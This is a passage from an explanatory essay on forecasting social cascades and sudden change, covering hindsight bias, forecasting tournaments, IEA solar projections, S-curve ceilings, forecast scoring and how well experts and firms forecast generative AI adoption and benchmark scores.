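| A style of art, from up to 40 paintings | 16.3 paintings | 3.5 |
| A new vegetable juice | 3.6 small cups | 1.5 |
| Whether someone was bad, unlucky or unhappy, from up to 10 bad signs | 5.3 signs | 3.5 |
| Whether someone was good, lucky or happy, from up to 10 good signs | 5.5 signs | 3.4 |
| A five-day trial of an email service | 3.4 days | 3.0 |
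| A job applicant, from essays | 3.8 essays | 2.1 |

Boredom does not explain the gap for the paintings, because everyone had to look at all 40 regardless of when they decided. The people making predictions also did not imagine more variety than there was, since they had seen thumbnails of the whole set. The email trial is the only case in which the same people made a prediction and then had the experience. It also has the smallest gap, though a five-day trial leaves little room for a large one.

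People needed about as many good signs as bad ones, so the asymmetry between decline and improvement did not appear here. This may be because these participants were forming a first impression, whereas O'Brien and Klein's earlier participants were deciding whether an existing state had changed.

The essay experiment is the most relevant to cascades because it tested judgements about other people. Klein and O'Brien asked 124 business students to write exactly as many essays as a hiring manager would need to form an impression, and warned them that they would lose the imaginary job if they wrote too many or too few. Real hiring managers then read the essays and stopped when they had seen enough, which was usually sooner than the students expected.

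People who overestimate how much evidence others need may also overestimate how long others will take to join a cascade. This is an inference, since none of the seven studies involved a cascade, and it assumes that people treat others' switching as evidence. A manager who thinks that workers need to hear four colleagues praise a new tool, when two would be enough, will expect the tool to spread more slowly than it does.

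Near the tipping point, a slight overestimate of people's thresholds would greatly change the forecast. In the earlier threshold example, with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.3, everyone takes part within 36 rounds. An observer who overestimated each person's threshold by one percentage point would put the average at 26 and forecast that participation would stop at about 3 per cent.

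There are good reasons to doubt the inference, though. Making up one's mind carries almost no risk, but joining a strike or a march can lose someone their job or worse, and a person's threshold for joining depends on that risk. Klein and O'Brien expect people to gather more information when the stakes are high, but they don't know whether predictions would rise to match. Quick judgement can also slow a cascade. Someone who decides after two news reports that the protesters are hooligans may pay little attention to the next ten.

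Klein and O'Brien's later paper, *Threshold Violations in Social Judgment*, describes ten experiments in which 5,542 people set a rule in advance for when they would reward or punish someone. Some who had promised to punish someone after three bad acts did so after two, while others waited for a fourth. Klein explains this by separating the stage of setting a standard from the stage of applying it. A survey that asked people how many others would have to protest before they joined in would measure only the first stage, so the answers could be too high or too low.

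### What Americans think has changed

People could correct their expectations by comparing them with earlier changes if they knew how large and fast those changes were. Psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana tested whether people know this in a 2022 paper, which Mastroianni describes in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. They used 51 questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly over at least ten years. Each of 943 participants saw 20 of the questions and estimated how the public had answered in the earliest and latest polls.

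The average estimate overstated the change on 57 per cent of the questions, understated it on 20 per cent and had the wrong direction on another 20 per cent. It was about right on only two questions. People knew, for example, that more Americans would now vote for a woman for president than in 1978, but they greatly exaggerated the increase. Opposition to a relative's interracial marriage has fallen from between 40 and 50 per cent in 1990 to single digits now, and people underestimated that fall. Support for banning assault weapons had fallen from 58 to 48 per cent, but people thought it had risen by about as much.

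Mastroianni and Dana's "wrong direction" group also includes questions where people saw a change that hadn't happened or missed one that had.

Older people, who had lived through more of these changes, did no better than younger ones. Mastroianni and Dana attribute these errors to a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. In a second study, people overestimated shifts towards liberal positions, most of all for the positions they thought best indicated a person's politics.

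People also infer changes in opinion from official decisions. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. Respondents' own support hadn't changed, but they now thought other people were more supportive. Anyone who waits for others' approval before acting might respond to such a ruling as if public opinion had changed.

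In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about people's sense of change. They combined Mastroianni and Dana's results with two other American surveys, covering 2,236 people in total, and asked whether people knew which attitudes had changed more than others. In each survey, the correlation between average perceived change and actual change was 0.71 or 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. Among people who thought an attitude had changed at all, 70 per cent got the direction right.

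The two papers differ mostly in their standard for what counts as knowing. Mastroianni and Dana's test is hard to pass. They had about 370 estimates for each question, so if individual estimates typically varied by 20 points, an average off by just over two points would count as a clear error.

But a correlation can be high even when people get the sizes badly wrong. If three attitudes had shifted by 2, 5 and 10 points and people guessed 8, 20 and 40, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Getting the direction right 70 per cent of the time is also less impressive given that random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Vartanova and colleagues argue that people could not work out which attitudes had changed fastest from a general belief in progress. But they could use a belief that varies with the issue. People who assumed that the most liberal-sounding positions had gained most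 would do fairly well if that were true, even if they hadn't noticed any particular change.

Americans seem to have a fair idea of which attitudes have changed but a poor idea of how much. Misjudging the amount of change is the more serious problem for someone trying to judge its speed.

Vartanova and colleagues also found that people tended to underestimate the very fastest changes, including the rise in support for gay marriage. Imperfect knowledge alone would produce this pattern, so it is not direct evidence that people miss rapid social change. If guesses and actual changes had the same average and spread, then with a correlation of 0.71, the typical guess for a change two standard deviations above average would be only 1.4 standard deviations above average. The slowest changes would be overestimated for the same reason. These surveys also covered shifts that took decades, and recognising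 a past change is a different task from forecasting the next one, as Vartanova and colleagues point out.

### Remembering a surprise as a forecast

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think that it was more predictable than it was or that they had predicted it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, measured it using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trip, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked them to recall their forecasts, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students also said which events they believed had happened.

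About three-quarters of the students generally recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent two weeks after the forecast and 84 per cent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent recalled giving lower probabilities than they had, a share that could be due to chance.

The table's figures come from lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers. The figures are approximate because some points on the lines are based on five or fewer answers.

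| Original forecast | Recalled forecast, if the student thought it happened | Recalled forecast, if the student thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

Ordinary forgetting would have affected both columns in the same way, so the difference between them comes from what the students believed had happened in the meantime.

The students' original forecasts were fairly accurate, except that they underestimated unlikely events. They later believed that 16 per cent of the events they had given a 5 per cent chance had happened. Students could have discovered this weakness from their original questionnaires but not from memory, because hardly any of the events they recalled rating below 30 per cent had happened.

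Knowing the outcome also changes which causes seem important. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four groups read the same account with different endings, including a British victory and a Gurkha victory. Fischhoff and Beyth report that people in such experiments think the ending they heard was more likely all along, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. They suggest that when people try to make sense of an outcome, they give more weight to facts that fit it and forget or reinterpret the rest.

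Young people's anger about failing public services helps explain the fall of Madagascar's government in 2025. But young Moroccans were protesting about schools and hospitals in the same weeks, and their government survived, so an observer in September could not have predicted from the anger which of the two governments would fall.

It can be reasonable to revise one's view of the past after learning what happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one government in ten is fragile, with a 30 per cent chance of falling within a year, and that the rest have a 1 per cent chance. If the forecaster doesn't know which kind a government is, they should give it about a 4 per cent chance of falling. If it does fall, it was probably fragile, and the forecaster can reasonably raise their estimate of the risk it had faced to about 23 per cent. They would show hindsight bias if they remembered having given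 the 23 per cent estimate before the government fell.

That false memory hides the forecaster's mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 protest movements a 5 per cent chance of toppling a government, and four succeed. The written forecasts implied one success, so they were probably much too low. Now suppose the forecaster kept no record, and remembers giving the four successful movements a 40 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent. The remembered forecasts imply 2.4 successes, which is much closer to four. They are also higher for the movements that succeeded, although the real forecasts were the same for all 20. Many of the experts in *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, likewise claimed to have given higher odds to what happened than they actually had.

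People can remember that a change surprised them. About three-quarters of the East Germans surveyed after the Berlin Wall opened still said they had not seen the revolution coming. But without forecasts from 1988, nobody can tell how many of the others had actually expected it.

To remember a forecast accurately, the forecaster has to write it down and look at it again afterwards. Making the forecast is not enough. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have said before the trips, and their answers showed much the same bias as those of students who had. For a possible cascade, the written forecast should give the probability that it will start by a certain date and a separate estimate of how long it will then take. Otherwise someone who expected a government to fall slowly, and not for years, can later remember only that they expected it to fall.

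## How well experts forecast sudden change, and when surprise is an error

Forecasting tournaments avoid errors of memory by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments run during the coronavirus pandemic. In the first, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of data on 12 measures of American society, such as party support, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. They then forecast each measure for every month from May 2020 to April 2021.

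The organisers compared the teams with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: averaging past figures, adding random changes to the latest figure, and extending a straight line. The social scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, people's stated tendency to associate careers with men. They beat the public on only four. In the second tournament, which began that November with 120 teams and six more months of data, social scientists beat all three methods on five measures, but their errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those from extending a straight line.

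In the first tournament, the teams expected too little change on many measures, especially in the first six months. Their forecasts mostly began near the last figures they had, from March 2020, when the pandemic was taking hold. Because the pandemic was an outside shock, the tournament is a poor test of whether experts can foresee a cascade. But the shock doesn't explain why the teams did so little better than the simple methods, which used the same data and ignored the pandemic.

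### Solar power, too low for years

Forecasts of solar power were wrong for much longer, and were almost always too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected in its influential annual outlooks from 2002 to 2010 that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace. The world added 50 gigawatts that year. The IEA's 2015 outlook projected a total of 1,405 gigawatts in 2050, but *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the world had installed 1,610 by 2023.

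Even the IEA's ambitious scenarios for solar power were too low. In its 2022 scenario for reaching net zero emissions, annual solar additions peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040, according to a column in pv magazine. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF counted 655 gigawatts in 2025. The columnists had studied three decades of IEA outlooks and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency was not bad at forecasting in general.

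The IEA replies that its scenarios show what might follow from particular policies, not what will happen, and that governments adopted stronger policies after 2015. That is a fair defence of a figure for 2050, but the agency's five-year forecasts had the same fault. Carbon Brief, a climate news website, found in 2016 that these forecasts consistently showed renewable growth dropping in the first year and then staying at the lower level, although growth had increased every year for a decade. In 2021 the IEA raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by another 25 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

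The adoption of solar power encourages further adoption mainly by lowering its price. Under a rule of thumb called Wright's law, the cost of some technologies falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Each buyer therefore makes the technology slightly cheaper for the next, even if the two never hear of each other. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, while the projections averaged 2.6 per cent and none reached 6 per cent.

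Many of the models included minimum costs for solar power and limits on how quickly the world could build solar farms. Modellers added these because Wright's law could otherwise lead a model to project faster growth than seemed physically or socially possible. The worry was reasonable, but every such limit lowered the projected growth. This differs from the exponential growth bias of people who extend a curve by eye, because the modellers slowed the growth on purpose.

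Biased judgement fits solar power best of the three explanations for a missed cascade. The history of costs was public, and a 2010 forecast that applied Wright's law to it, without any such limits, was far more accurate about 2020 costs than the projections by the IEA or the modelling teams.

### Technologies that came late

Forecasters of self-driving cars made the opposite mistake. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first public service began in June 2025 in Austin, Texas, with a small number of cars and an employee in each. Waymo, Google's sister company, announced plans in 2018 for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day within a few years. In spring 2025 it provided about 250,000 paid trips a week.

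Both companies stood to gain from high expectations, so their announcements may not have been their best guesses. The announcements were also mostly wrong about when adoption would start, because the cars took longer than promised to drive safely without a human driver. We can't infer from that delay how quickly the cars will spread once they can drive safely on their own. Solar analysts could study decades of falling costs, but nobody in 2019 had a comparable record of driverless taxis to extrapolate.

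*MIT Technology Review*'s list of 40 breakthroughs gives a broader but rougher indication of optimism about new technology. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that only four of them had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. More than 40 per cent of the technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 came true, but over some 35 years. Ten billion dollars is also a high bar, and an investor who could pick four such technologies out of 40 would be doing well. The list is better evidence that most promising technologies stay small for a decade than that the magazine's editors were bad judges.

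### Growth rates and ceilings

Even when a technology has clearly taken off, its early figures reveal much less about where it will stop than about how fast it is growing. In the standard S-curve, with N adopters now and a ceiling of K, the growth rate at any moment is:

r(1 − N/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate. When adoption is at 2 per cent of its ceiling, the growth rate is still 98 per cent of r, whether the ceiling is a small club or the whole population. The ceiling has a visible effect only once adoption is a good part of the way to it.

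The table compares the product from the earlier S-curve example, which everyone eventually adopts, with one that only 30 per cent of people will ever adopt. Each quarter, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who will adopt later doubles for the first product and grows by a factor of 2.24 for the second.

| Quarter | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
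| 3 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 24.4% | 19.8% |
| 7 | 39.3% | 24.4% |
| 8 | 56.4% | 27.2% |
| 9 | 72.1% | 28.7% |

In the first five quarters, the differences between these products are smaller than the margin of error of a survey of 1,000 people. So an analyst in quarter 5 could know the growth factor to within about 12 per cent and still not know whether the ceiling was 30 or 100. A survey would probably show the difference by quarter 6, but the second product is then two-thirds of the way to its ceiling.

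Better statistics can't do much about this, but other evidence might help. A forecaster can ask who has no use for the product, or what obstacles will arise when it becomes common.

Solar power ran into such an obstacle in 2026. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected the world to add 649 gigawatts in 2026, about the same as the year before. By the end of November 2026 it expected only 556, 15 per cent less than in 2025. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects a similar fall, from 634 gigawatts to 547. BloombergNEF's analysts say that most of their profession seriously underestimated solar power for nearly two decades, but they now say the forecasts were too optimistic.

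Most of the fall is in China. Solar farms all produce at midday, so the more of them a province has, the less their power is worth at that hour. In June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing new projects a fixed price, which exposed developers to the collapse in midday prices. Solar advocates writing in pv magazine, who criticised other forecasts as too low, had expected annual additions to reach 1,000 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. Their forecast may prove too high, since the IEA now expects 632 gigawatts in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658.

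One bad year is too little evidence to estimate solar power's final ceiling. On a symmetrical S-curve, annual additions peak when total capacity reaches half its ceiling, so a peak in 2025 would imply that the world will eventually have only about twice the solar capacity it had then. But both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, and cheap batteries could raise the ceiling by storing midday power for the evening.

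### A perfect forecast that looks wrong

The solar forecasters could have done better with the facts they had. Some forecasters can't, and yet they may look just as foolish afterwards.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a population has adopted something, and that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that adoption tips. In the year it tips, it jumps to 80 per cent and stays there. A forecaster who knows all this still can't name the year. The average forecast for year t, in per cent, is:

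10 + 70 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

| Year | Chance that adoption has tipped | Average forecast | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 39% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 47% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 56% | 80% |

The average rises smoothly, as in a forecast of steady growth, although adoption in every possible future is either 10 or 80 per cent. A city that prepared for the year 5 average of 39 per cent would be preparing for a level that cannot occur. The median is a level that can occur, but it stays at 10 per cent for six years and then jumps to 80 in year 7, only because the chance of having tipped passes one half that year.

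Which number is the better summary depends on how misses are penalised. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that the average is the best forecast if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median is best if the penalty is the size of the error. In year 3, a forecaster who says 10 per cent will be out by 19 points on average, and one who says 29 per cent by 28 points. If large misses count for much more than small ones, 29 per cent is the better forecast.

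Now suppose that adoption tips in year 3. The forecast for that year had a median of 10 per cent and an average of 29 per cent, but actual adoption is 80 per cent. The forecaster will seem to have predicted far too slow a change, despite having the odds exactly right. There is also a 35 per cent chance that adoption has not tipped by year 10, and then the median forecast of 80 per cent for that year will make the same forecaster seem to have predicted far too fast a change. Only results from many such populations would show how good the forecast was. Among 100 of them, about 27 would have tipped by year 3, and average adoption would be close to the forecast average of 29 per cent.

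This forecaster will also seem to keep postponing the change. At the start, the probability that the change will have happened passes one half in year 7. If three years go by without a tip, a good forecaster should move that point to year 10, still seven years away, because the hazard rate is constant.

Real forecasters don't know the hazard rate, so they should revise their estimate of it as quiet years pass. If a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent a year, the first estimate is again 10 per cent. Five quiet years make the lower rate more plausible and should bring the estimate down to just under 7 per cent. People who feel that a change is overdue are adjusting in the wrong direction, unless they have a separate reason to think that pressure is building.

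### Judging forecasters by the disasters

The public mostly takes an interest in forecasts after a dramatic event. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn people before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists three years later.

Lerch and colleagues show how badly this habit can mislead. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a part that nobody can. The perfect forecaster predicts the knowable part. The extremist adds 2.5 to that prediction, a huge exaggeration when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

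| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is about four times as inaccurate overall but more accurate on the extreme cases. The highest outcomes tend to be those in which the unpredictable part happened to be large, so honest forecasts look too low beside them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this gives forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe an incentive to exaggerate the danger, since nobody will check the years in which nothing happened.

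Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a famous correct prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. They use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Extreme outcomes are rare, so sensible forecasters seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that those who do are more often people who overreact to whatever signals they get.

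Suppose two of 100 start-ups will become giants. A careful analyst names two candidates and gets one right, while a reckless analyst names 40 and happens to include both. A magazine that interviews whoever foresaw the two giants will prefer the reckless analyst, even though the other 38 picks were wrong.

The remedy is to sort cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, and then check whether the forecaster was calibrated.

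### Revisions that others could have predicted

Predictable revisions can also show that a forecaster who has followed only one subject is making an error. A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows, so nobody with the same information should be able to predict whether the next revision will, on average, raise or lower it.

Forecasts for the imaginary population pass this test. At the start, the average forecast for year 5 is 39 per cent. After one year, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing has happened and the forecast falls to 34 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it jumps to 80 per cent. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is again 39 per cent. Several small downward revisions in a row are normal because the small chance of a large rise balances them.

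The IEA's solar figures fail this test. Unearthed counted at least 15 annual outlooks that expected no growth in the yearly market for renewables, and each proved much too low. If every outlook had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of 15 misses on the same side would be about one in 16,000. The outlooks covered overlapping years, so the true chance is higher. But anyone who noticed the pattern could have guessed the direction of the next revision. The disappointment of 2026 is far too small to balance earlier figures that were wrong by a factor of ten.

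A single missed revolution isn't enough to show that a political analyst expects too little change. That would take a series of dated forecasts, including those for governments that survived, most of which were too low.

### Forecasts that can be checked

A forecaster can give separate estimates of onset and speed quite briefly. For example, they might put the chance of a cascade starting at 10 per cent in each of the next five years, and give an even chance that, once started, it will climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in less than a year. They also need to give a separate range for the final level.

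It also helps to publish the whole distribution. Suppose there is a 59 per cent chance of 10 per cent adoption in year 5 and a 41 per cent chance of 80 per cent adoption. The mean is 39 per cent, and people given only that figure may plan for a gentle rise. If they are given both outcomes and their odds, they know to prepare for either, or to wait and keep their options open.

Forecasters can also write down in advance which observations would raise the hazard rate, and by how much. Suppose a government has a 1 per cent chance of falling in any month, and an army unit refuses orders in half of the months when such governments fall but in only 5 per cent of other months. A refusal is then ten times as likely in a month when the government falls, so it multiplies the odds of a fall by ten and raises the chance to about 9 per cent. The government will probably still survive the month. Calculating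 this beforehand helps forecasters avoid ignoring a refusal or overreacting to it.

About ten of every 11 such refusals will be false alarms, much as with the models of political instability. The record has to include them, because nobody can judge whether a warning was worth having without knowing how often such warnings were wrong and what harm each false alarm did.

Finally, the scoring has to cover many cases. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and over many cases forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If each event has a 10 per cent chance, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent will average 0.09, and one who always says zero will average 0.10. The second forecaster scores better when the event doesn't happen, which is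 nine cases in ten on average, but much worse when it does. That forecaster still has a 35 per cent chance of being ahead after ten independent cases, and about an 11 per cent chance after 50.

Researchers have tested some of these habits, though not on social cascades. In forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that about an hour of training, which included starting from the past frequency of similar events, made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Way and colleagues describe a test of a method that forecasts a range of future technology costs. Researchers used only the data available at each past date to make roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. This is encouraging for technologies whose costs fall steadily,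 but revolutions have no comparable record of past data to forecast from.

In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams with experience of earlier tournaments or published research on the topic did slightly better, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for the same six months fell by about a fifth once they had data from the start of the pandemic. Teams that revised an old forecast did no better than newcomers with the same data.

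## What forecasts of AI adoption got right and wrong

Businesses, experts, enthusiasts and superforecasters (people selected for excellent records in forecasting tournaments) have recently made numerical forecasts about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code, images or other content on request. They predicted what it would be able to do, how much money it would make or how many people would use it by given dates. They greatly underestimated some of these things and overestimated others, so any overall verdict on whether people expected too much or too little of AI depends on which questions are included.

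### How many people use AI

Correct figures for AI adoption range from about 6 to 78 per cent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025.

| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce employed by firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
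| Workers who used generative AI for work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |

The share of working hours is lower still, at 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

These figures can all be true at once. Suppose a country has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 1,010, so 2,000 people have jobs. The large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI. That is 18 per cent of firms, but they employ 59 per cent of workers. If half the staff at those firms use AI, about 30 per cent of all workers use it. If they use it for a tenth of their working time, AI is used in about 3 per cent of all working hours. American firms are similarly uneven in size. Those with at least 250 workers make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they are the most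 likely to use AI.

Measured adoption also depends on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, which would exclude a bakery that used it only to write advertisements. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share of firms using AI was 10 per cent in September by the old question and 17.3 per cent in November by the new one. A forecast of 11 per cent for the end of the year would have been about right under the old wording but about six points too low under the new.

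Another estimate, based on payment records, is that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data seem to come from customers of Ramp, a payments company, and these firms may well buy software sooner than the average small business.

### What businesses expected of themselves

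The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared firms' answers from 2023 to 2026 with the share that reported using AI six months later. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they expected.

In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by only 14 per cent, according to TechInformed. Goldschlag's figures imply that about 4 per cent of firms were using AI at the time, so the forecast was off by only about half a percentage point, roughly the same error as a forecast of no change.

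The most recent forecast was more impressive. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change would have been about three percentage points too low.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error at no more than 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries. Finance and professional services firms were still underestimating their own adoption at the end of 2025. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but want a longer data series before concluding that. There is also very little data yet on how well firms forecast their answers to the new survey question.

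Each firm was predicting only its own behaviour, so individual mistakes could cancel out. If three firms in a hundred planned to adopt AI and didn't, while three others adopted it without having planned to, the forecast of the total number of adopters would still be correct.

Firms' plans also give some indication of whether adoption is a cascade. A firm that will adopt AI only once 30 per cent of its competitors have done so may honestly report no plans while the figure is 20 per cent. If many firms were like this, stated plans would fall well short of actual adoption once a cascade began. The period of faster-than-expected growth fits that pattern. But Goldschlag found that firms' expectations began to rise in August 2024, while use was still following its earlier trend, and that use sped up about six months later. Many firms had apparently decided to adopt before the acceleration showed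 up in the figures. They may still have been copying one another, but slowly enough to plan ahead.

### Hours of work

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report forecasts from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. They also survey superforecasters and members of the public. Between June and November 2025, they asked what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI. The median expert said 4 per cent for 2025, 8 per cent for 2027 and 18 per cent for 2030, as quoted in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Superforecasters gave similar answers, but the public's median for 2030 was 10 per cent.

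The actual figure for 2025 was 5.7 per cent, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who is on the panel, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too low. This one was too low for an unusual reason. LEAP had shown its forecasters a figure of 2 per cent for 2024, taken from an early version of the national survey paper. The survey's economists later gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1.

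The experts had forecast that use would double from the figure they saw, but on the revised figures it grew by only about 40 per cent, from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent. They underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth. If they had seen the revised starting figure and still expected use to double, they would have forecast about 8 per cent, which is too high. The growth of 40 per cent is uncertain, because the range for 2024 is wide enough to include the result for 2025.

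Of the three explanations for a missed cascade, hidden information fits this case best, although nobody was hiding anything. The experts answered in the second half of 2025, so they were mostly estimating how much people already used AI.

The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. The table combines results reported by Allen, Murphy and colleagues, Todd, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, and in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The last column divides the share of hours by the share of workers, which roughly estimates the share of their time users spend with AI.

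| Survey round | Workers using generative AI for work | Work hours using generative AI | Share of a user's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 31.0% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Late 2025 | 40.7% | 5.7% | 14% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 6.3% | 14% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 13% |

AI use rose for a year and a half and then fell by nearly five points. Each recent survey round includes about 3,500 workers, so chance sampling would not normally produce a fall that large. The decline could be real, or the online panel could have attracted different people that summer. The next few rounds should help to show which.

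Adding one survey round greatly changes the forecasts for 2030. Extending the trend from late 2024 to May 2026 gives 13 per cent of hours by the end of 2030 if growth is linear, and 23 per cent if the growth rate is constant. If the trend is measured to August instead, the same methods give 8 and 10 per cent. The experts' median forecast of 18 per cent looks reasonable on the May figures but much too high on the August ones. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a median forecast of 9 per cent or less for 2030 and another quarter giving 30 per cent or more.

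Average use per user, shown in the last column of the table, has hardly changed, so most of the growth in hours up to May came from additional users. FRED Blog's article on time savings nevertheless concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. Both could be true if new users use it only a little and lower the average.

Researchers have also tried to predict which jobs AI will affect most by giving occupations "exposure scores". Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared several sets of scores with actual use. Depending on the set, the scores explained 5 to 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of autonomy at work tended to use it more than predicted.

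### Test scores

Forecasts of AI capabilities were fairly good for 2025 but have since fallen far behind. Around the start of 2025, a group of 421 people forecast the best scores AI would achieve by the end of the year on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The research organisation Epoch AI published the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
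| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |

Most of the forecasters came through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the general public. On these tests, bullish forecasts turned out to be about right.

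LEAP's experts were more cautious. They expected AI to score 31 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and 75 per cent by the end of 2030, but Todd reports that it reached 94 per cent in September 2026. They also gave AI only a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. One such event wouldn't prove that 10 per cent was a bad forecast. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, is harder to defend.

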